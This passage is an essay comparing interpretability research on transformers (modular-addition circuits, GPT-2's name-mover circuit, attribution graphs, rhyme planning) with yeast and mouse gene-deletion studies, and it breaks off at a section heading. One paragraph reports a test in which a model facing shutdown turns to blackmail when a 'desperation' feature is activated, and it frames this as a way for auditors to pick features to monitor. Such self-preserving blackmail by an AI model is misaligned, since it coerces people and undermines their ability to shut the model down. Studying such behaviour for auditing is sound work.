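In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the others. At first the network memorized the training pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on the rest too, a late jump that researchers call grokking. The network had evidently learned a general method, which Nanda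 and colleagues tried to read from the weights.

### Adding by rotation

The method they described also works on a 12-hour clock. The network represents each number as a point on a circle, using the cosine and sine of its angle. One hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240°, or (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, or (−1, 0). To add the two angles, the network uses the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

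sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

These give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from that point. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. On a clock with 113 hours, the neighbours would score 0.998.

The network avoids this problem by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. Suppose that each hour is a turn of 150° on a second circle. The wrong answers 1 and 3 score −0.87 on that circle, which cancels their score on the first. The correct answer, 2, scores 1 on both circles, for a total of 2, while the best wrong answers total 1. The trained network used five circles, on which adding one to a number moved it 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places round.

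If this account is right, removing any of the five circles from the network's output should hurt its performance, and removing everything else should not. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five sharply raised the network's loss (a measure of its error), while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. These results count as prediction, the second of the three grades. They could check the account on every possible input because there are only 12,769. But they could not predict when grokking would happen in a new training run.

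### A second way to add

Later the same year, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported networks that seemed to add differently. The identities above require the network to multiply one input's cosine by the other's. An attention head can do this because its attention weights depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues made some networks always give both numbers equal attention, which made multiplication much harder, but these networks still learned to add.

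Zhong and colleagues called the original method Clock and the new one Pizza. In Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 8 and 6 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies towards 7 o'clock. 9 and 5 also add up to 2, and their midpoint lies in the same direction but nearer the centre. For 1 and 1, the midpoint is at 1 o'clock, directly opposite 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line from 1 to 7, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on to find the sum. The method fails for 10 and 4, which are on opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is the centre and every line passes through it.

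So Pizza, unlike Clock, predicts errors for numbers that lie nearly opposite each other. Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one of the circles in a network with fixed attention. Its accuracy fell to 33% overall, and to zero at certain distances between the two numbers. An ordinary transformer showed no such dependence on distance. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, but the Clock formula still explained 75%, which might have left a researcher who had thought only of Clock fairly satisfied.

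Researchers have since questioned whether there are two methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out the same, more abstract procedure, in which each circle narrows down the answer and the circles together determine it. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues reanalysed networks that Zhong's group had published and found the same disc of midpoints in the supposed Clock network as in the Pizza one. They conclude that Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

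The dispute is about how the network combines the two numbers. Everyone still agrees about the circles, and the predictions about removing them did not depend on the disputed step. Similarly, Jacob and Monod's predictions about mutants still held after the discovery that the repressor was a protein. But Nanda and colleagues had described their network as fully reverse-engineered. If researchers can misread a one-layer network that adds two numbers, they can certainly misread a larger one.

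A circuit can also look complicated because researchers are using the wrong coordinates. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every possible frequency, which suggested a messier method than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the numbers' usual order caused this appearance. On a clock with seven hours, starting at 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3 gives the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 before returning to 1. In this order, multiplying two numbers means adding their steps from 1. For example, 2 is two steps from 1 and 4 is four steps, so 2 × 4 is six steps, which leads back to 1, where 8 falls on a seven-hour clock. With the numbers reordered this way, the network uses only a few frequencies, as it does for addition. Mathematicians already knew about this reordering, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a language model's coordinates should be.

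### Who gets the drink?

Nanda and colleagues trained their own network on a task with a known mathematical structure. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had already tried something harder in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studied one behaviour in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". On sentences of this type, it gives the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

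By patching connections one at a time, starting from the output and working backwards, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads. It works in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before and pass on where.
2. Other heads use this information to reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. The last heads copy the name that still has their attention, which is "Mary".

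When Wang and colleagues set every head outside the circuit to its average activity, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. They left the MLP layers running and did not explain them. The 26 heads also don't fully explain the behavior, partly because the model has backup heads that take over when others are missing. Wang and colleagues searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and in the worst case the gap was 87% of the original preference.

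If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose wrongly more often. To test this, Wang and colleagues added a sentence between the two mentions of John, such as "Mary had a good day". The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

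This is also a prediction, and it concerns sentences unlike those the researchers had used to find the circuit. It is much less exact than the formula for the lac repressor, because the circuit gives the direction of the change but not its size. Taken literally, the three steps rule out both names and leave nothing to copy, yet the model still preferred "Mary" 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of such sentences without the circuit, and that some heads reacted to the second "Mary" in ways their analysis does not cover.

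### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph uses features instead of whole attention heads, and shows how they influence one another as a model produces one output from one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to make one:

1. **Train a replacement model.** Researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the output of the model's MLP layers using only a few active features at a time. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output there and at all later layers. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which did not include the easiest ones.
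2. **Add error nodes.** For the prompt in question, researchers calculate the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation, and add it back as a constant. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original. The error nodes have no explanation, but they show how much the features miss.
3. **Freeze the attention.** Researchers copy the attention weights from the original model's run and hold them fixed. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features. If an earlier feature has activity 2 and the connection has weight 0.3, it contributes 0.6, and this number goes on the arrow. The graph therefore shows what information moved between positions in the text, but not why the heads moved it.
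4. **Prune.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Keeping only the most influential features typically cuts their number tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of features remain, and researchers sort them by hand into groups with similar meanings.
5. **Intervene in the original model.** The graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by suppressing or activating groups of features in the original model and checking whether the results match.

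### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorized the answer, or it might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph contains both a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" and a longer one in which "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. The "Texas" features then combine with features for saying the name of a capital to activate features for saying "Austin".

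Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they tested them. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it give answers that were not capitals. The way the researchers intervene automatically produces some agreement of this kind inside the model, so they give most weight to changes in its answer.

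The researchers then took the features that represent California from a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the new features had only made the model produce words related to California, "Los Angeles" would have been just as natural an answer, so the part of the circuit that selects a capital was evidently still working on the new state. By itself, the graph explains only an answer the model had already given. The suppression tests showed that it could also predict what suppressing features would do, and the swap showed a small degree of control, over one answer to one prompt. Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required activating the new features more strongly.

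Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found the same intermediate step in another model, Llama 3.1 8B. They traced the circuit through the model's own neurons instead of training a second network to extract features. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. This makes it less likely that the step through Texas is an artifact of the transcoder.

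### Rhymes chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, so the model had not waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at the line break, the probability of the final word changed, but doing the same at other positions had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it, such as "like".

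To test this more widely, they activated the "rabbit" or "green" feature at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time, so the intervention works, but not reliably. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder misses some of the features.

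The plan's location varies across models. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), steering at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme in every model tested, but steering at the line break changes it in only some of them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, suppressing the features for one rhyming sound and activating those for another makes the model switch rhymes. So choosing a rhyme early seems to be common, but a researcher cannot use a circuit found in Claude 3.5 Haiku to determine where to intervene in a different model.

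Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those, they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that "a quarter" is a subjective estimate on selected prompts and does not measure how well the graphs predict interventions. By contrast, the biologists who studied the lac repressor reported all 17 of the strains they predicted, including the ones with a systematic error. The published graphs show that a circuit can sometimes predict what a language model will do, but not how often it would do so on prompts chosen by someone else.

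### Predicting the effect before the experiment

A circuit is more convincing if it predicts something researchers would not have guessed without it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found such a circuit in a small model trained on Python code. During training, they forced most of the weights to be zero (all but about one in 1,000 in their sparsest models), so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far. If the average is high enough, the model writes two closing brackets.

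The circuit tracks opening brackets by averaging over the tokens, so the average falls as a list gets longer. Two opening brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.025 over 80. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to leave out the second closing bracket in long lists, and it did. More surprisingly, ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This prediction is better than the one about Mary and John because it follows from the circuit's arithmetic and specifies whether errors become more or less common as the list grows.

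However, sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt they will ever match the most capable models. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

For dense models, researchers would like to know which of several similar features will change the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results from May, describes two features related to green that are active when a model answers "What is the color of grass?" The texts that activate them most strongly look alike, and so do the words they promote. But suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

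Their connections to later features explain the difference. The feature that changes the answer leads to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other leads to features for writing colour codes in software, so it ought to matter when the question asks for a colour code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

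They then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature could change the answer to a given prompt. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. On their scale, 0 means the right feature always came first, and guessing would give about 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
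|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The first row is notable because features are usually named from the texts that activate them, and here using those texts was hardly better than guessing. Connections helped only a little. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 puts the right feature at position 2.4 on average, compared with 3 for guessing. Anthropic calls the problem "far from solved". The groups were deliberately hard and there were only ten, so the result is a weak form of prediction from connections alone.

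The same update describes a higher-stakes test scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognizes the test and refuses to take part. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections suggesting that it was involved in acting on desperation rather than just talking about it. Activating that feature made the model resort to blackmail, while activating the others did not. An auditor could use this to decide which feature to monitor. The result falls short of full control because it doesn't show that blackmail can be prevented without side effects.

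*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) tests whether attribution identifies important features better than simpler methods do. Attribution here estimates how much the output would change if a feature's activity changed slightly. The researchers used one set of prompts to select up to ten features per task, then ablated them on held-out prompts. In every combination of model and task, features selected by attribution had a larger average effect than features selected because their activity correlated with the task. Attribution therefore helped predict how much a feature would matter on new prompts, but not what the feature does.

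The clearest prediction of what features do comes from *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies attribution graphs to an image-generation model. One graph, for the concept "bat", contained some features that were active on the word and others that were not but supplied its associations. The researchers took five of each. They expected that suppressing the features on the word would remove or replace the object, and that suppressing the associated features would keep the object's shape but remove its identity, turning a baseball bat into a plain wooden stick.

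They used 16 prompts to generate 48 images for each intervention. The people or tools that labelled the images had no information about which intervention had produced them.

Suppressing the associated features kept the object's shape but removed its identity in 87.5% of images, compared with 27.1% for the features on the word "bat". Suppressing the features on the word replaced or removed the object in 45.8% of images, compared with 6.3% for the associated features. The simpler method of ranking features by their activity on the word would have missed the associated features, which the graph revealed. All ten features came from a single graph and worked across all 16 prompts, but they concern only one concept. They also gave uneven control, since the object survived more than half the time when the researchers tried to remove it.

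## Why does removing a part often change so little?

Suppressing a few features can turn a picture of a baseball bat into a plain stick, and flies without a working PAX6 gene have no eyes, but many removals have much smaller effects. Biologists learned how common these small effects are when a large group of laboratories deleted nearly every gene in baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, one at a time.

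### Deleting every gene in yeast

In *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome*, Giaever, Chu and colleagues (2002) describe deleting 5,916 genes, about 96% of those then known. They replaced each gene with short DNA sequences that identify the strain, like a bar code. They could then grow thousands of mutants together in one flask and measure the bar codes to see which strains were falling behind.

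On a rich medium with plenty of glucose, yeast could not grow without 1,105 of the genes, or 18.7%. About 15% of the surviving strains grew slowly. Deleting any one of the remaining genes, roughly 69% of the total, had no measurable effect on growth.

The cell might have spare copies of these genes, but this explains only a few of them. Giaever and colleagues found a similar gene elsewhere in the yeast genome for 8.5% of the nonessential genes and 1% of the essential ones. Copies therefore do seem to protect the cell, yet more than 90% of the nonessential genes have none. (These figures are probably a little low, because the group left out nearly 100 genes that were too similar to others to delete individually. They included the main pumps that remove sodium from the cell.)

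A gene may also do a job that the cell doesn't need in the laboratory. Yeast can do without its genes for making lysine, for example, if the medium contains lysine. *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast* (2008) reports 1,144 tests of the deletion strains, using various chemicals and environmental stresses, and found that 97% of the deletions affected growth in at least one test. The percentage depends on how small an effect counts, since with so many tests some strains will look slow by chance. But most "nonessential" genes are evidently nonessential only under the usual conditions, much as an ablation result may hold only for the prompts tested.

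Giaever and colleagues also found that most of the genes a cell switches on in a given condition aren't important for its growth there. When yeast grew on galactose, fewer than 7% of the genes whose messenger RNA rose significantly were needed for the best growth. In very salty medium, the figure was below 1%. Many genes that the cell did need showed no significant change in activity.

### Normal limbs without their enhancers

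A part can have a backup that isn't a copy of it. In *Enhancer redundancy provides phenotypic robustness in mammalian development* (2018), Osterwalder, Barozzi and colleagues deleted ten enhancers from the regulatory DNA of mice. Each was strongly active in the embryo's limbs and lay near a gene needed for normal limb development. Mice without these genes have defects ranging from extra digits to no limbs. But none of the deletions visibly changed the limb skeleton, and in nine cases the nearby gene's activity didn't change significantly either.

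The ten enhancers included three pairs in which both members lay near the same gene and were active in overlapping parts of the limb. The team then deleted both members of each pair. Mice missing both enhancers of a gene called Gli3 grew an extra thumb, and mice missing both enhancers of Shox2 had thigh bones with too little hardened bone. Mice missing the third pair still had normal limbs.

Osterwalder and colleagues tested what each enhancer contributes in mice that have only one working copy of Gli3 and therefore a split thumb. Deleting either enhancer next to the working copy gave the mice a sixth digit, and deleting both gave them several extra digits. The enhancers' effects on gene expression are therefore additive. They look redundant in a normal mouse because it has more Gli3 activity than its limbs require, so it can lose one enhancer without visible harm to its skeleton.

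Other genes have this kind of safety margin too. According to *Spatial regulation by multiple Gremlin1 enhancers provides digit development with cis-regulatory robustness*, mice can lose about 80% of the expression of Grem1, another limb gene, and still have five digits. *Partially Redundant Enhancers Cooperatively Maintain Mammalian Pomc Expression* describes a brain gene that mice need to keep a normal weight. In adults, one enhancer supplies about 80% of its expression and another about 20%. Mice have a normal weight without the weaker enhancer, are mildly obese without the stronger one, and are extremely obese without either. These contributions add up in adults, but in early embryos the two enhancers depend on each other, and deleting either one leaves very little expression.

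Sometimes a removal seems harmless because nobody has looked closely enough. The commentary *The hypothesis of ultraconserved enhancer dispensability overturned* discusses enhancers that have hardly changed during mammalian evolution, although mice can survive without them. On closer examination, some strains of mice lacking such enhancers near a brain gene had up to 15% lower body mass, and some had lost 62% of one type of neuron.

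### Mutants that compensate

The spare enhancers were already active before anyone deleted their partners. Cells can also change in response to a mutation. *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2019) describes zebrafish and mouse cells in which disabling one gene made related genes more active.

El-Brolosy and colleagues found that the breakdown of the mutant gene's faulty RNA triggers the increased activity of related genes. Many disabling mutations put a stop signal too early in the gene, and cells destroy RNA that contains such a signal. When the team blocked this destruction, the response weakened or disappeared. The missing protein was not the trigger, since the related genes stayed just as active when the team gave mutants normal RNA for it. Injecting unstable RNA also made the related genes more active in normal embryos,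 which were not missing any protein.

El-Brolosy and colleagues also deleted whole genes, or the promoters where copying starts, so that the cell made no faulty RNA. These mutants generally did not compensate, and they had worse defects. Zebrafish with a small disabling mutation in egfl7 look normal, while fish in which the team deleted the entire gene have pronounced defects in their blood vessels. A biologist who had studied only the small mutation could have concluded that the fish do not need the gene. (Knockdowns, which reduce a gene's product without changing the gene, can produce artefacts of their own.)

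### Scoring an interaction

To find parts that cover for each other, biologists delete two genes and compare the result with what the separate deletions predict. Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, did this for most pairs of yeast genes, using the score

ε = W<sub>ab</sub> − W<sub>a</sub> · W<sub>b</sub>

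W<sub>a</sub> and W<sub>b</sub> are the fitnesses of the single mutants, meaning their growth rates relative to normal yeast, and W<sub>ab</sub> is the fitness of the double mutant. If the genes act independently, each deletion should slow growth by the same percentage whether or not the other gene is present, so the expected value of W<sub>ab</sub> is W<sub>a</sub> × W<sub>b</sub>.

If each single mutant grows at 0.98 of the normal rate, the double mutant should grow at 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96. If it grows at only 0.30, ε is 0.30 − 0.96 = −0.66. No one could predict this from the single mutants alone. Costanzo and colleagues, in their supplement, use −0.12 as a strict cut-off for a negative interaction and treat most pairs below −0.35 as "synthetic lethal", meaning that the cell survives either deletion but not both. By this rule, the label also covers some double mutants that are alive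 but very sick.

A positive score means the double mutant does better than expected. Two genes might code for parts of a single molecular machine that the cell can do without. If losing either part breaks the machine and reduces growth to 0.70, losing the other too does no further harm. The double mutant also grows at 0.70, compared with an expected 0.49, so ε is +0.21.

Whether two mutations seem to interact depends on the rule for combining their effects, as it did for the double mutants of the lac repressor. For the two mild mutants, adding the losses would have predicted almost the same fitness as multiplying the fitnesses. But if two mutants each grow at half the normal rate, multiplying predicts that the double mutant will grow at a quarter of the normal rate, while adding the losses predicts that it won't grow at all. A double mutant that grows at a quarter of the normal rate therefore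 shows no interaction if we multiply and a strong positive interaction if we add.

### 23 million double mutants

Costanzo and colleagues automated the crosses and made about 23 million double mutants, some of which repeated a gene pair with different mutations. They found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. Only about 1,000 yeast genes are essential by themselves under standard conditions. Yeast can survive losing any one of some 3,300 others, but dies if it also loses a particular partner gene. These nonessential genes form about 10,000 such synthetic lethal pairs.

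The map also helped Costanzo and colleagues work out what genes do. Genes that work together tend to interact with the same other genes, so biologists can group genes by comparing their interactions. Six poorly understood genes had very similar interactions, which pointed to a shared pathway. These genes also interacted strongly with genes for making certain amino acids, and one of those amino-acid genes interacted with the genes for importing them. The researchers suspected that the pathway affects this import. When they tested mutants of the pathway, an import protein was in the wrong place and the cells took up less of the amino acid phenylalanine. Their prediction about the mechanism came from patterns of interaction that deleting genes one at a time would not reveal.

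A negative score doesn't prove that two genes back each other up. Yeast die without an essential gene, so Costanzo and colleagues used weakened versions of these genes. Of 44 protein complexes made mostly from essential genes, 35 had mainly negative interactions among their own members. These members don't back each other up, but a cell that can tolerate one slightly faulty part in a vital machine can't tolerate two. Complexes made mostly from nonessential genes were more likely to show positive interactions, as in the example of the broken machine. Interpretability researchers who combine ablations could face the same problem, since weakening two parts may give an interaction of the opposite sign from removing them completely.

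Most pairs of genes don't interact. The average gene had negative interactions with about 2% of the genes tested and positive ones with about 1%, so a biologist who always assumes no interaction will usually be right. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with simple formulas. In one task, the models had to predict how altering two genes changes the activity of all the others, after training on the effects of each alteration alone. None of the models did better than adding the two separate effects, which amounts to assuming no interaction.

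Researchers have since disagreed about how to score these models. Altered cells differ from untreated cells in some of the same ways whichever gene is altered, so a model can look accurate just by predicting those shared changes. According to EMBL workshop slides (2025), Miller and colleagues have replied that deep models do outperform "uninformative baselines" on well-calibrated measures. Those baselines are easier to beat than the sum of two measured effects, so the reply does not by itself overturn the result on double perturbations. But the sum always predicts that the two genes don't interact, so even if it has the best average score, it can't identify the few pairs that cover for each other.

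### Self-repair in language models

Language models can also compensate for missing parts, as with the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reported that when a whole attention layer is ablated, a later layer can compensate for part of the effect. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so the models had not learned to compensate from training with missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and later parts sometimes overcorrected.

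This differs from what El-Brolosy and colleagues found in cells. In a model, the repair happens during a single run, when later parts receive a changed residual stream and produce different outputs. Ablation does not change the model's weights, and nothing in the model gradually increases production of a substitute.

Removing a part can also change little when no other part takes over its job. A transformer rescales the residual stream before calculating its output. If ablating a head makes the stream smaller, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer. Some heads also lower the score of an answer that earlier layers favour. Suppose two heads each add 3 points to the answer's score, and a later head subtracts half the total, leaving 3. If a researcher ablates one of the first two heads, the later head subtracts only 1.5, so the final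 score falls by 1.5 points instead of 3.

The choice of measurement matters here as it did for the mouse limbs. Suppose a model scores the right answer 3 points above the closest wrong one, and two heads each add 2 points to that lead. Removing one head leaves a lead of 1, so the model still answers correctly. Removing both puts the right answer 1 point behind, so the model gets it wrong. A researcher who records only the answers will conclude that the heads back each other up, when in fact their contributions simply add. Researchers have to measure the scores to tell the two cases apart.

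### Backups and overlaps

Researchers use "redundancy" for two patterns that have opposite effects on an ablation experiment. The table gives an invented example of each, with losses as a percentage of the model's task performance.

| Pattern | Loss without A | Loss without B | Sum | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel backups | 5% | 5% | 10% | 80% |
| Overlapping parts | 50% | 50% | 100% | 60% |

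Parallel backups can each do the other's work, so single ablations make both look unimportant. Removing either of two overlapping parts causes much of the same damage, for instance because A works mainly by feeding B. Single ablations show that both parts matter, but adding up the losses counts the shared damage twice. In yeast, parallel backups produce negative genetic interaction scores and overlapping parts produce positive ones.

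*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports that features have overlapping effects in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells rather than on text. Kendiukhov extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder, chose eight groups of three, and ablated the features in each group singly and in every combination. On average, ablating two features together had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and ablating three had 0.59 times the sum. Of 5,000 measured effects on later features, 4,703 were smaller than the sum and seven were larger.

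Kendiukhov suggests that each feature carries a redundant copy of the same information. But redundant copies should produce the opposite result, with little loss from ablating one feature and a large loss from ablating all three. The ratios may not show overlap either. In another experiment in the same paper, Kendiukhov measures effects by Cohen's d, an average difference divided by a measure of spread. If the ratios also use Cohen's d, and the spread is in how much an ablation's effect varies between cells, then unrelated features of equal strength would give similar ratios. Ablating them together adds their average effects but also increases the spread, by √2 for two features and √3 for three. The expected ratios are therefore 1/√2, or 0.71, and 1/√3, or 0.58, which are very close to the reported ones. A group mixing features for DNA repair and cell division also had a ratio of 0.56, which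 counts against the overlap explanation because features from different pathways should overlap less than features from the same one.

Backups can also affect which circuit a researcher finds. Automated methods often delete a network's connections one at a time and keep only those whose loss does noticeable damage. If either of two connections can do the job, the method deletes the first one it tests and keeps the second, which is now essential. Testing them in the reverse order would produce a different circuit for the same behaviour.

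In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found this kind of variety in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence. After A B C D and later A B C, for example, the model should produce D. They extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits contained different connections, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models copy rare words in a special way, because connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

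Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a difference by training small transformers to switch between two rules depending on a cue. The tests correctly found two mechanisms. The researchers attribute the variety among the copying circuits to redundant or compensating routes. That is plausible, but their transfer tests show only that the circuits are interchangeable. Showing that two routes back each other up requires removing both and finding more damage than would be expected from removing each one separately.

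### The cost of testing combinations

The obvious remedy is to remove several parts together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Yeast's roughly 6,000 genes form about 18 million pairs and 36 billion groups of three. Costanzo and colleagues point out that deleting pairs is not always enough. If a gene has a duplicate that can replace it, biologists have to delete both copies and a third gene to find out what the duplicated pair interacts with. Their map of gene interactions covers only one set of growth conditions, and about 1,000 of the 5,400 genes they examined showed few interactions.

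Ablating a feature takes much less work than breeding a yeast strain, but even a small model has many combinations of parts to test. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and researchers have to repeat each test on many prompts. Features form far more combinations. Kendiukhov took 17.7 hours to ablate 4,065 features from one layer of Geneformer one at a time, using just 20 cells. At the same rate, ablating all the pairs would take about four years, and all the groups of three more than 5,000 years.

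Researchers could test only some of the pairs and predict the others. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) tried this on a small artificial network whose redundant and complementary pairs were already known. A predictor trained on a sample of ablations estimated the effects of ablations outside the sample. Increasing the number of paired ablations in the sample from 4 to 56 cut its average error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The predictor recovered the redundant pairs well, but not the complementary ones. Choosing which pairs to test by an informed rule worked no better than choosing them at random.

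Narrowing the search with single ablations is also risky, because ranking parts one at a time can miss those whose importance depends on other parts (Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2026, cited in Tomaszewski). In yeast, strong negative interactions are most common between genes with related functions, so biologists can start with those genes, but only if they already know a good deal about what the genes do.

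Researchers can also remove a whole group at once, as Wang and colleagues did with sets of heads in GPT-2 small. One such test can show that the model depends on something in the group, even if removing any single member changes little. It doesn't show which members compensate for which others. Testing every possible subset of the 26 heads in their circuit would take about 67 million ablations per prompt.

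## Why does the same part act differently in different settings?

Even testing every combination of parts would show how they act in only one setting. Giaever and colleagues used a laboratory strain of yeast, S288c, to work out which genes it needs, but other strains of the same species need a slightly different set.

### One gene, two strains

Dowell, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Genotype to Phenotype*, compared two strains of baker's yeast, S288c and Σ1278b. The strains can mate and have healthy offspring. Their genomes differ about as much as those of two people, and 46% of their genes are identical. Dowell and colleagues deleted about 5,100 genes in Σ1278b, one at a time, and checked whether the same deletions killed both strains.

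The yeast strains Σ1278b and S288c share 894 essential genes. Another 44 are essential only in Σ1278b and 13 only in S288c, so 94% of the genes essential in either strain are essential in both. A biologist who assumes that a result from one strain holds in the other will usually be right, but can't tell from that strain alone which genes are the 57 exceptions.

To find out what causes this difference, Dowell and colleagues took 18 genes that S288c can lose without harm but Σ1278b cannot. They crossed S288c cells lacking one of these genes with normal Σ1278b cells, and counted how many of the offspring that inherited the deletion survived. Each offspring gets a random mix of the two genomes, so half of these offspring should live if survival depends on having the S288c version of one other gene, and a quarter if it depends on two. In all 18 cases the counts suggested that survival depended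 on several such modifier genes, with at least two needed even in the two simplest cases.

Later work has complicated this picture. In *The modifiers that cause changes in gene essentiality*, Batté and colleagues found 39 genes that S288c needs but at least one natural strain can do without. They tested about 800 genes in 18 strains, according to van Schie and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Protocol for mapping gene essentiality changes in yeast*. Usually a single modifier gene was responsible, though it tended to differ between strains. Single modifiers may have been more common partly because Batté's group started with genes that S288c cannot lose, whereas the earlier 18 crosses started with genes that it can. *Complex modifier landscape underlying genetic background effects*, a follow-up on the original two strains, again found several modifiers in most cases, but only one for a few genes, including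 two that yeast uses to make the amino acid cysteine.

The number of exceptions is also uncertain. *Transposon insertional mutagenesis of diverse yeast strains suggests coordinated gene essentiality polymorphisms* compared 16 strains by a different method and found that, on average, two strains differ in their need for 136 genes, which makes 57 look unusually low. Milder effects vary more. For *The impact of the genetic background on gene deletion phenotypes*, Galardini, Busby and colleagues (2019) deleted 3,786 genes in four strains and grew the mutants in 38 conditions. On average, 18.5% of the deletions' effects changed from one strain to another.

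A gene can be essential in one strain and dispensable in another even if its protein does the same chemical job in both, because the rest of the cell determines whether that job is needed for survival. If one other gene explains the difference, biologists can take it into account and again predict what deleting the first gene will do. But if many other genes are involved, and they differ from strain to strain, biologists may have to repeat much of the work for each new strain.

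### Adding a second repressor

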